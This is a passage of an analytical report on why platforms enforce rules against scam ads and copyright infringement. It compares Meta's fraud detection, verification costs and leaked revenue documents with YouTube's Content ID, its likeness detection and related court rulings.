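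Fraudsters also hide the evidence through cloaking, in which the advertiser's server checks who is visiting the landing page. It shows an ordinary shop to visitors who seem to be the platform's reviewers and the scam to people who tap the ad on a phone. The platform can respond by visiting the page from ordinary home connections and checking it again after the ad starts running, but this takes more work than reading the ad once.

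An advertiser that loses its account can open another. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts set up to post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. Operating in bulk makes fraud harder to eliminate, but accounts that share a payment card or page template can also be easier to connect than those of separate fraudsters. After Meta ended a crackdown on fraudulent advertising from China, new Chinese advertising agencies brought in more prohibited ads within months. This is weak evidence that fraudsters can outwit enforcement, because Meta had also lifted its freeze on admitting new agencies.

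### When most flags are wrong

Even a good classifier gives mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Take 100,000 ads and a system that catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | If 1% of ads are fraudulent | If 10% of ads are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent ads | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent ads flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
| Honest ads flagged | 4,950 | 4,500 |
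| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 67% |

The system is equally accurate in both columns. But when only 1% of ads are fraudulent, there are 99 honest ads for every fraudulent one, so wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ads produces far more flags than catching 90% of the fraudulent ones. For 95% of its flags to be right while it still catches 900 fraudulent ads, the system could wrongly flag only about 47 of the 99,000 honest ads, or one in 2,100. If 10% of ads are fraudulent, it could wrongly flag about one honest ad in 190.

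This difficulty is serious, but it shrinks as fraud becomes more common, so it is a weaker excuse for a platform with a lot of fraud. Any platform can also reduce the difficulty by concentrating on the kinds of advertiser among whom fraud is common.

A second check also helps. If the company put the 5,850 flagged ads from the first column through another test with the same error rates, it would flag 810 of the fraudulent ads again but only about 248 of the honest ones. Its flags would then be right 77% of the time, but it would miss another 90 frauds. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, so the second has to use new information. Running a similar classifier again would mostly repeat the first one's errors.

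The base rate also matters less if the company does something milder than blocking. Blocking 5,850 ads to stop 900 would hurt many honest businesses, but asking those advertisers for identity documents would burden them much less.

### Collecting the missing reference

When a scam impersonates a real person, the company can compare the scam's images with genuine pictures of that person. In October 2024 Meta announced a test of facial recognition against "celeb bait", its name for scam ads that misuse images of public figures. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) describes how its ordinary classifiers first review the text, images and video of every ad. If they flag an ad as a possible scam that uses a public figure's image, the software compares the faces in the ad with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. It compares them using embeddings,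 which Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* defines as numerical values that represent a face's visual characteristics. If the faces match, Meta still has to decide whether the ad is a scam, because celebrities also appear in plenty of honest ads.

The match provides the kind of new information that a second check needs. In the earlier example, the advertiser's score was stuck at 80%. If, among suspicious ads, a confirmed celebrity face were five times as common in fraudulent ones as in honest ones, a match would raise that score to just over 95%.

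Meta reported in September 2025 that, in testing, the technology more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait ads the company detected and removed. If the number of such ads stayed the same, Meta had been catching fewer than half of them before. Meta also said that user reports of celeb bait, as a share of all ads shown, fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025. That drop is harder to interpret, because Meta had introduced other measures in the same period and many people who see a scam ad don't report it. Nearly 500,000 public figures had the protection by then, and more than 500,000 had it later, according to Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams*.

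The method still depends on the original classifiers, because only ads they flag reach the face comparison. Comparing every ad with every enrolled face would produce false matches. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a face checked against 500,000 people would have a 39% chance of at least one false match.

Face matching also depends on having pictures of the person. Information Age's *Meta tests facial recognition tech on celeb scams* pointed out that Meta had not said where it would get pictures of celebrities without a Facebook or Instagram account, such as Brad Pitt and Emma Stone. Most private people don't have this protection at all. Face matching also would not have helped the Canadian air force recruiter whose account was hijacked, because the face on the account was her own.

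YouTube's likeness detection searches the platform's videos for the faces of people who have enrolled. To enroll, a person over 18 submits a government ID and a short video of their face, from which the software makes a template. According to YouTube, the software then scans each new upload once for matching faces. It does not scan older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). The enrolled person reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video, file a copyright complaint if it reuses their own footage, or leave it up. The matches can include genuine footage, and YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire before removing it.

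Access began with well-known people and widened quickly. YouTube announced the project with the Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, in December 2024 and opened the tool to creators who share in its advertising income in October 2025. A pilot for politicians, officials and journalists followed in March 2026. In April, YouTube opened the tool to celebrities, whether or not they had a channel, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May, any creator aged 18 or over could enrol. The tool remains experimental and is not available in every country.

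Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. In September YouTube added voice recognition to make the matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December YouTube began offering musicians a tool that finds AI imitations of their singing, as announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026).

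There is little evidence of how well the tool works. By March 2026 creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few videos, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). A month later, eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026) described the number of removals as very small. The low numbers could mean that deepfakes of enrolled people are rare, that the software misses them, or that people don't mind most of what it finds. An audit like the one of Content ID could distinguish between these explanations by having volunteers enrol and then upload deepfakes of themselves.

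Both systems are evidence against a purely technical explanation, because the companies turned part of the impersonation problem into a matching problem by collecting reference faces. Facebook had already used facial recognition to suggest names for people in users' photos from 2010 until 2021, when it shut the feature down amid privacy concerns. Meta therefore failed to recognise celebrities' faces in scam ads partly because it wasn't trying to.

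Laws on biometric data, however, restrict the collection of faces in some places. Meta brought its system to the UK, the EU and South Korea only in 2025, after talking to regulators. It asks public figures in the UK and the EU to opt in, whereas elsewhere it at first enrolled people unless they opted out. Reference faces also help only against scams that use a known face, so they can't detect a fake shop with an invented name.

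### Checking who is paying

Advertiser verification can reduce fraud without anybody judging the content of an ad. Much of its effect comes from making it harder for banned advertisers to return. Suppose a fraudster earns $300 from an account before the platform closes it, and a replacement costs $10. Closing accounts then does little to reduce the fraudster's profit. If a new account requires an identity document and a matching live video, and a usable stolen identity costs $400, the fraud loses money, even though the platform's classifier is no better than before. Like the entry fee in Hua and Spier's model, verification works only if the platform also catches some of the fraudsters.

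Verification also gives the classifier better data. Once the company knows that one person controls 40 accounts, a complaint against one counts against all 40. The European Commission lists advertiser verification among the steps Meta could take.

Fraudsters can get round these checks by hijacking a verified business's account, paying somebody to lend their name, or registering a real company in a country where the police are unlikely to pursue them. The checks also require staff and put off some honest advertisers. But reading a document and comparing two faces are much easier than judging whether a stranger intends to deliver concert tickets, and banks have long made similar checks on new customers. A company that doesn't check who its advertisers are makes fraud harder for itself to detect.

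### What a match leaves undecided

Copyright enforcement also involves hard questions that matching does not resolve. The same ten seconds of a song produce the same fingerprint in a pirated copy, a licensed advertisement and a critic's review. The software does not have access to the contract that licenses the advertisement. Whether the review is fair use depends on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the song.

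Ownership is a similar problem, because Content ID relies on what rights holders state about their own works. Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube does not require rights holders to say when a copyright expires, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has ended. Classical music is especially difficult because many orchestras record the same pieces. In their audit, Content ID might mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for a 2010 recording by somebody else. It flagged 45% of the classical uploads that should have been free of claims.

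YouTube leaves most of these questions to the people involved and does not mediate copyright disputes. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool*, written for rights holders who file many complaints, reminds them to consider fair use before they ask for a removal. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* tells uploaders to dispute a claim only if they are confident that they have all the necessary rights.

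Likeness claims raise the same questions. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes four grounds for disputing a claim that YouTube introduced in August 2026. An uploader can argue that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it was not altered or made with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. Better face matching would help only with the last of these. Confirming consent requires a document, and someone has to judge whether a video is parody.

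Copyright enforcement looks technically easy partly because YouTube acts before anyone has determined whether the use was lawful, and leaves the uploader to object if it was. Meta could treat suspicious advertisers similarly, by suspending their ads at a score of 80% and letting them appeal with proof of who they are and what they sell. Its classifiers could already support that policy, but it would interrupt honest businesses more often.

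## The copyright record of YouTube's Content ID

US law does not require YouTube to filter uploads, so the company's reasons for building Content ID are evidence about what drives strong enforcement.

### Why YouTube built a filter

Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in late 2006, when the site was full of unlicensed television clips and music videos. Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount Pictures, sued for $1 billion in March 2007, and record labels threatened to do the same. Arnórsson and colleagues describe Content ID, which YouTube launched later that year, as a response to this pressure.

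YouTube won most of the case. In 2010 a federal judge in New York held that the DMCA's safe harbour protected the company, because knowing that users infringe in general is different from knowing about particular infringing clips. An appeals court accepted that distinction in 2012 but sent the case back because a jury might find that YouTube's staff had known about particular clips. The judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the two companies settled in 2014 without disclosing the terms.

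Other rights holders suing alongside Viacom also argued that YouTube had forfeited its safe harbour by offering its matching tools only to chosen partners. The court rejected this argument in its 2012 ruling. The statute does not make immunity depend on monitoring, so a company that monitors voluntarily can choose whose works it protects.

Litigation risk was still a good reason to build the filter, because nobody knew in 2007 how the case would end. The filter also limited what YouTube could lose, since Viacom sought no damages for the period after the filter came into use in early 2008. Litigation risk is a weaker explanation for why Content ID kept growing after YouTube won. By July 2016, when Tubefilter (2016) judged YouTube to be on "fairly safe ground" legally, YouTube had paid rights holders $2 billion through the system, twice the total of two years before. But dropping the filter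 would have invited new lawsuits, so fear of liability may have helped keep it in place.

YouTube also needed licences for music and television that only the labels and studios could supply. In September 2006, six months before Viacom sued, Warner Music agreed to license its catalogue, and YouTube promised to build a system that would identify Warner's music in users' videos and report the royalties due. YouTube therefore built the filter partly to get a licence. Viacom accused YouTube of withholding protection from owners who refused to license their works.

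Content ID lets owners claim videos instead of only blocking them, partly because YouTube and the owners share the advertising income. YouTube had paid rights holders $9 billion through Content ID by December 2022 and $12 billion by December 2024, or about $1.5 billion a year between those dates. YouTube puts its spending on copyright tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars" in total, and it keeps part of the advertising income, so Content ID may well pay for itself.

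That income is small compared with the rest of YouTube's business with creators and media companies, to whom it paid more than $70 billion in the three years to January 2024. Access to the licensed catalogues may therefore have mattered more to YouTube than the ads on claimed videos. One company's history is not enough to separate these motives, especially because the threat of a lawsuit also strengthened the owners' position in licence negotiations.

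### Two and a half billion claims

YouTube has published figures on its copyright enforcement since 2021. The first set, announced in its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, showed over 722 million Content ID claims in six months. The table combines the company's later figures, including those for 2024 in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

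| | Second half of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | about 2.2 billion | 2,502,941,368 |
| Rights holders with access | 7,791 | 7,703 | 7,626 |
| Rights holders who used it | 4,511 | 4,564 | 4,454 |
| Content ID's share of all copyright actions | over 99% | 99.43% | 99.48% |
| Share of claims that uploaders disputed | 0.41% | under 1% | 0.51% |
| Share of disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 66% | 70% | 67% |

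Claims rose by 14% in 2025 while the number of active rights holders fell slightly. The increase doesn't show that the system got better at catching infringement, because claims also rise when people upload more videos or owners add more reference files, and one video can receive several claims.

Content ID accounts for 99% of copyright actions on YouTube, but this figure counts a claim that diverts a few cents of advertising income the same as a formal request that removes a video. It shows how far YouTube has automated copyright enforcement, but is weak evidence of how much harm each tool prevents.

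In 2024 rights holders with Content ID access still made about 6.9 million claims by hand, or 0.31% of copyright actions. YouTube's *Transparency Report* says the software misses some uses because uploaders disguise the material or use very little of it. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims, compared with 0.54% of the automated ones. People may make more mistakes than the software, but they also handle the harder cases that it misses.

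### What a low dispute rate shows

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's summary of YouTube's report for that year. About 8.7 million of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour, equal to 0.35% of all claims. The published figures don't show what share of mistaken claims uploaders disputed, so they can't establish the error rate. Assuming every successful dispute exposed a mistaken claim, Content ID would be wrong about once in 290 claims if uploaders disputed every mistake. If they disputed only one mistake in 20, there would be about 173 million mistaken claims a year, or 7% of the total.

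Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a mistaken claim. Many earn no advertising income, so they lose nothing when the claimant takes the revenue from their video. Others don't know whether their use is lawful. Persisting is also risky, because a failed appeal can lead to a copyright strike, and YouTube can close a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days.

The effect of these deterrents may be visible in YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023. Rights holders rejected 1,405,147 disputes in that period, and in 94% of those cases the uploader went no further. Some of these uploaders presumably accepted that they were wrong, but others would probably have won an appeal. In 2025, uploaders who appealed against a rejected dispute won 75% of the time, though that rate wouldn't apply to everyone who gave up, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

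Uploaders' success rate in disputes can also overstate how many disputed claims were mistaken, because an owner with a valid claim may not bother to contest a dispute over a few cents. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 claims in which rights holders accepted eight disputes and let the other 21 expire.

Courts almost never settle disputes over Content ID claims. In 2025, only 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached the stage where the rights holder must sue or the video is restored. Fewer than 1% of those, at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit.

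In 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticised YouTube for treating large numbers of claims and continued uploads as proof that Content ID works. It argued that creators who are angry with YouTube have nowhere comparable to go. This argument makes their continued uploads weaker evidence that the system works, but it doesn't show that the claims against them are wrong.

### An audit with known answers

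Arnórsson and colleagues knew the copyright status of the music they uploaded, so they did not have to rely on disputes. They made 15,740 videos with blank screens and kept them private so that only YouTube's software could react to them. They measured two things separately. Matching accuracy is how often Content ID names the right work when it makes a claim. Enforcement accuracy is whether it claims the works it should and no others.

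The main test used 4,000 copyrighted recordings, each a 30-second clip from the streaming service Spotify. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them, almost always naming the right work, but missed the other 1,814, or 45%. Arnórsson and colleagues estimate that 40% to 46% of detectable uses escaped a correct claim, after allowing for clips that the software might be unable to recognise even with a good reference file.

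The 45% is a share of recordings, and Content ID probably misses a smaller share of infringing uploads. The sample included obscure tracks by design, and only about 8% of it came from the three major labels. People reuse popular songs more often, and Content ID catches those more reliably.

The mistaken claims on classical music came from a separate sample of 790 recordings. The music was out of copyright, and the performers had released the recordings under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The software identified the right composition in 93% of its claims but never identified the right recording.

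The audit also tested works whose copyright has expired in the United States but not in Europe, such as Shostakovich's First Symphony. His Fifth is still protected in both places. Rights holders can limit a claim to certain countries, yet 49% of the claims on works that were free to use in the United States still applied there, compared with 62% for works protected there. Among works by the same composer, the gap shrank from 13 percentage points to between 6 and 10. Rights holders seem to choose the countries for a composer's whole catalogue without checking each piece, and better matching software would not correct that error. The audit did not cover fair use, where the hardest disputes arise.

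### A filter for some owners and a form for the rest

YouTube's copyright tools provide a good test of the complainant-power explanation, because large and small owners have the same rights under section 512.

YouTube offers three main copyright tools. Anyone can use a web form to ask YouTube to remove particular videos. The Copyright Match Tool, open to more than three million channels by the end of 2023, searches for copies and shows them to the owner, who decides what to do about each one. The third tool, Content ID, is the only one that makes claims automatically and pays owners.

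In 2025, 295,531 rights holders used the web form and 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, but only 4,454 used Content ID. Content ID users made an average of about 560,000 claims each, while web form users obtained about nine removals each. Much of this gap exists because people copy hit songs far more often than home videos, so the averages cannot show whether a small owner gets worse protection for each infringement.

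In the audit, major-label recordings were more likely to be claimed than equally popular recordings from other labels. The gap was widest among obscure recordings, where independent labels often lack the protection that majors get. The chance of a claim rose by 67 percentage points from the least to the most popular track for independent labels, but by only about 25 points for the majors.

Missing reference files probably cause the gap, but it is less clear why they are missing. YouTube gives direct access to Content ID only to owners of large, often-copied catalogues and expects them to have staff to manage claims. Smaller owners can go through a distributor or another intermediary, which usually takes a fee or a share of the income. Some owners try and fail to get access, while others decide that the income wouldn't cover the cost. Arnórsson and colleagues could not tell these groups apart,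 so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of exclusion.

More than 9,000 rights holders had access to Content ID in December 2022. The number had dropped to 7,791 by the end of 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed One Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in Six Months* (2024), and to 7,626 in 2025. YouTube attributes the recent removals to regular checks on whether partners still need the tool.

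The jazz composer Maria Schneider challenged the restrictions in court in 2020 on behalf of herself and other small copyright owners. In 2023 the judge refused to let her suit proceed as a class action, and the case ended shortly before trial. Her original co-plaintiff, the company Pirate Monitor, had already dropped out after YouTube accused it of trying to qualify for Content ID by uploading its own films through disguised accounts and then reporting them.

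### False claims of ownership

YouTube defends the restrictions by arguing that open access invites abuse. A false request through the web form affects a few videos at most, whereas a bad reference file can affect thousands. In one case, a news channel supplied public-domain footage from NASA, the US space agency, as its own. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's.

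YouTube's review team judged that 6.17% of the videos reported through the web form in the second half of 2023 were targets of abusive requests, meaning likely false assertions of ownership. The rate was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool and 0.00% for the version of the form that Content ID partners use. Vetting probably explains part of the difference. But these rates include only the abuse that reviewers recognise, and reviewers may examine requests from trusted partners less closely.

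Some of the abuse is impersonation. YouTube's examples include complainants who pose as celebrities or large companies, and "backdaters" who pretend to have published a work before its real author. Two men also collected more than $20 million in royalties through Content ID by posing as the owners of Latin American music, which shows that a system can be very good at recognising songs but poor at detecting false claims of ownership. Both men later pleaded guilty to US federal charges.

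The audit found signs that vetting had not solved this problem. One publisher, LatinAutorPerf, made 81 of the 417 claims on the classical recordings, more than twice as many as any other claimant. Some claims by LatinAutorPerf and its affiliates named the wrong composer, attributing a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with "copyfraud", which means falsely claiming copyright in works the claimant does not control. They also warn that opening Content ID to everyone could make such claims more common. They suggest, as one alternative, giving small owners wider access to detection while requiring stronger proof of ownership before anyone can block a video or take its income.

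Flawed notices were common outside YouTube too. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google Search over six months in 2013. In about 4% of the requests, the reported material did not match the work it allegedly copied. Nearly 30% raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the material might have been fair use or the notice did not properly identify the work. The data are old and concern search results, but they show that automated complaints produced errors on a large scale when senders faced few consequences for them.

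Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes one such error, which affected the musician Samantha Shokin. In October 2026, Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos, used an automated takedown tool to claim ownership of her five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Shokin had the better case, but Media Nov kept its claim until someone with more influence asked about it. It dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site.

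### Article 17 in Europe

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads unless they meet conditions on licences, filtering and repeat uploads. It treats the platform itself as making its users' uploads public. Previously, platforms could rely on the ordinary liability protection for hosts. In the threshold formula, Article 17 raises H for a platform that does not filter.

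Member states had to put the directive into national law by June 2021. Content ID was almost 14 years old by then, so Article 17 cannot explain why YouTube built it. But the law may have affected who benefits from matching. In October 2021 YouTube opened the Copyright Match Tool, but not Content ID, to anyone who had submitted a valid removal request. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* described this as a sign that YouTube was changing its system worldwide to comply with the directive.

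The timing gives only modest support to the liability explanation. YouTube was already expanding its tools, and Article 17 was partly the result of years of lobbying by the music industry. YouTube also made the change everywhere at once, so places where the law changed can't be compared with places where it didn't. Its first report did not separate European claims from the rest. The growth in Content ID claims from 722 million in the first half of 2021 to about 1 billion in the second half of 2023 could reflect the new law, a growing site or both.

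Article 17 also prohibits filters from blocking lawful uses. When Poland challenged the provision, the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022 on the understanding that a filter must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. Content ID's record with classical music suggests that this distinction is difficult to make even where the law is clear and the software recognises the tune.

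### Cox v. Sony

US law moved in the opposite direction in March 2026. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, in 2018 for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly shared music illegally. A monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works.

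An appeals court had already ordered a new trial on damages. The Supreme Court went further and held unanimously that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, limited this liability to companies that induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Knowing that some customers infringe and continuing to serve them is no longer enough. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

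Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limits. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) also find the majority's reasoning easy to criticise, including its treatment of precedent and of the ordinary meaning of "intent". But they warn critics not to overlook the larger picture.

The ruling makes the DMCA's safe harbour less valuable. An earlier case had established that Cox did not qualify for it because it had not properly enforced its policy on repeat infringers, but Cox still escaped liability. Holland & Knight (2026) read the decision as confirming that the safe harbours are only defences and create no duties. A company that ignores a copyright notice still gives up a defence, but it may now be less likely to be held liable without it.

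YouTube is more exposed to copyright liability than Cox. US law also recognises vicarious liability, which applies to a company that has the right and ability to control an infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox because it charged customers a subscription whether or not they infringed. The claim fits YouTube's business better, since YouTube stores the videos, can remove them and sells ads beside them. YouTube would also still be subject to Article 17 in Europe.

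There is no sign so far that YouTube's enforcement has weakened, though its latest full-year figures are for 2025, before the ruling. Since then, it has extended matching to faces and singing voices. Its removal of Shokin's video in October also suggests that it still acts readily on complaints. If Content ID remains as strict over the next few years, licences and advertising income will seem more important reasons for that strictness than liability under US law, although European law could also explain it.

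Internet providers would offer a cleaner test because they don't depend on record labels for licences or share advertising income with them. The threat of liability was therefore their main reason to act on the labels' notices. If *Cox* leads them to stop suspending customers who infringe, while YouTube continues filtering, the contrast would show how much of copyright enforcement depends on a platform's business relationship with copyright owners.

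## Internal documents on fraud at Meta

Reuters obtained internal Meta documents in which staff discussed how much fraud to stop and what stopping it would cost. The documents span about four years and come from departments including finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety. They are more direct evidence than is available for YouTube, whose reasons for filtering uploads researchers have to infer from court records, licensing deals and the company's own statistics. Reuters described the documents in articles on 6 November, 15 December and 31 December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles.

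The leaked documents are good evidence of how managers at Meta reasoned, but they are a selection from one company. Somebody chose which documents to leak, and Reuters chose which passages to quote. A memo may also describe a plan that Meta never carried out, and a team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate its problem. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed many of Reuters' conclusions. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta complained that the leak concentrated on its attempts to measure fraud and left out much of its work to stop fraud.

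### How much Meta earned from scams

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. The total included ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, so not all of it came from fraud. Staff separately estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, which users saw 15 billion times a day, brought in about $7 billion a year.

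Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026) reports comments that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, made at an advertising conference in early 2026. She said that staff had deliberately included in the figure suspicious ads that nobody had shown to be fraudulent, and ads from honest businesses that scammers seemed to have copied. "Real scams", she said, "might" have made up 3% to 4% of revenue in 2024.

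Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so Amin's range comes to between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion. That is close to the $7 billion staff had estimated for the high-risk ads, so the disagreement is mostly about the other $9 billion.

None of these figures is the amount Meta would lose by blocking the ads. Meta sells space by auction, so when it removes a scammer, the space goes to the next bidder, usually at a lower price, and Meta loses the difference. Removing many scammers at once would cost more, because with fewer bidders the honest advertisers would pay less too.

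### Strikes and surcharges

Meta also counted strikes against advertisers it caught breaking the rules. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after flagging it at least eight times. Some big spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", collected more than 500 strikes and kept their accounts. YouTube, by contrast, can close a channel after three copyright strikes.

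Large customers run more ads, so the gap between eight and 500 strikes may not be favouritism towards them. Eight strikes against an advertiser with 20 ads is a rate of 40%, while 500 strikes against one with 100,000 ads is a rate of 0.5%. Reuters' articles don't give the rates for the accounts with 500 strikes.

The documents show that in 2024 Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more instead of removing it at that point. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but didn't say when. A Reuters reporter who went to the company's registered address found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing.

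Meta introduced these surcharges, which it calls "penalty bids", in 2024. Stone said they were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the surcharges kept some scam ads off users' screens.

The surcharge also weakens the incentive to ban an advertiser, as the threshold formula predicts. Suppose a suspected scammer pays $1 for each of 100 ad showings, and each showing costs Meta $1.50 in fines, refunds and lost users. A ban would lose Meta $100 of income but save it $150, so Meta is better off banning the scammer. Now suppose a surcharge doubles the price to $2 and the scammer buys only 40 showings. Users see 60 fewer scam ads, but a ban would now lose Meta $80 of income and save it only $60, so Meta is better off keeping the scammer as a customer.

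Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, argues that the surcharge is as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to stop scammers from placing them. He supports a proposal by Rob Leathern, a senior director of product management at Facebook until 2020, that platforms should have to give up whatever they earn from scam ads. The money could go to charities that fight fraud. A surcharge would then deter scammers without giving Meta a reason to want their business.

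### A limit on lost revenue

In February 2025 a manager told the team responsible for vetting suspicious advertisers that its work could cost Meta no more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. "Let's be cautious," the manager wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the message reads like an instruction to stay below it.

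Uren points out that a company willing to give up only $135 million to tackle a $16 billion problem will barely reduce it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the $135 million covers six months and the $16 billion a full year. It also leaves out the income Meta gets by reselling the ad space.

Meta's executives had set much larger targets for reducing income from banned ads. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024, they planned to cut these ads' share of revenue from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the guardrail. Meta could meet the target and stay within the guardrail only if other ads replaced most of the lost income, or if most of the reduction came from measures the guardrail did not cover. The target for 2026 was 6%, and Meta still planned to earn 5.8% of its revenue from banned ads in 2027.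 These revenue shares use the broad measure that Stone disputes.

These documents support the revenue explanation more directly than any outside audit could. Meta's public filings also support it, since they warn investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". But the limit also counts honest ads blocked by mistake, so it protects honest customers as well as income from fraud, and Reuters' account doesn't separate the two.

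### Fines of $1 billion

Meta's staff were certain the company would be fined over scam ads and expected the fines to reach up to $1 billion. In November 2024 they compared the cost of regulation with the income from scam ads that carried a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a consumer brand or a public figure. These ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which staff concluded was almost certainly more than the cost of any settlement with regulators.

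According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. Stone said this was not company policy. However, the decision fits the plan executives had taken to Zuckerberg the month before, which concentrated enforcement on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon.

Even a large fine is a weak deterrent if the company expects to pay it anyway, because removing one more scam ad doesn't reduce it. Liability for victims' losses, by contrast, grows with each successful scam. Staff calculated that European and British rules imposing such liability could cost Meta as much as $9.3 billion, more than the high-risk ads earned worldwide in a year. Meta also gave scams the highest possible score in its internal ranking of legal, regulatory, financial and reputational risks for 2025.

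The legal and revenue explanations are hard to separate here because Meta's staff compared the income from the ads with the penalties for running them, which were smaller. The threshold formula makes a similar comparison.

### The price of checking identities

In November 2024, Meta's staff wrote that identity checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". They believed Meta could introduce checks for all advertisers in any country within six weeks.

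According to the documents, introducing the checks would cost about $2 billion, and blocking advertisers that remained unverified could cost up to another 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. Meta also asked a company that verifies advertisers for Google for a price, and was quoted at least $20 per advertiser. One document described this as too expensive, but Stone said that Meta turned the company down because its process took too long. Meta also sells "Verified for Business", a subscription that combines an identity check with customer support for up to $349.99 a month. Managers feared that fewer businesses would pay for it if everyone had to be verified.

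The 4.8% estimate is an upper limit, and it would include income from honest businesses that neglect to send in their documents. In Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires verification, Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. Much of the income returned, because Meta showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. A 29% cut is substantial but leaves most scam ads in place, which fits Stone's remark that verification is "not a silver bullet".

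In November 2024, Meta staff suggested that the company publicly commit to verifying every advertiser, which would let it set its own timetable and definitions. They planned to announce this in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it after the leadership changed its mind. Reuters found no explanation for the change.

Meta chose what its staff called a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it. A "playbook" set out how to delay such laws. A year before a country was likely to act, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme and ask for time to try it. Six months later it would require checks for new and risky advertisers, and if the law passed anyway it would ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

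Technical difficulty explains little of this. Meta could check identities within weeks and expected the checks to work. Its staff objected mainly for financial reasons.

### Whose complaints Meta acted on

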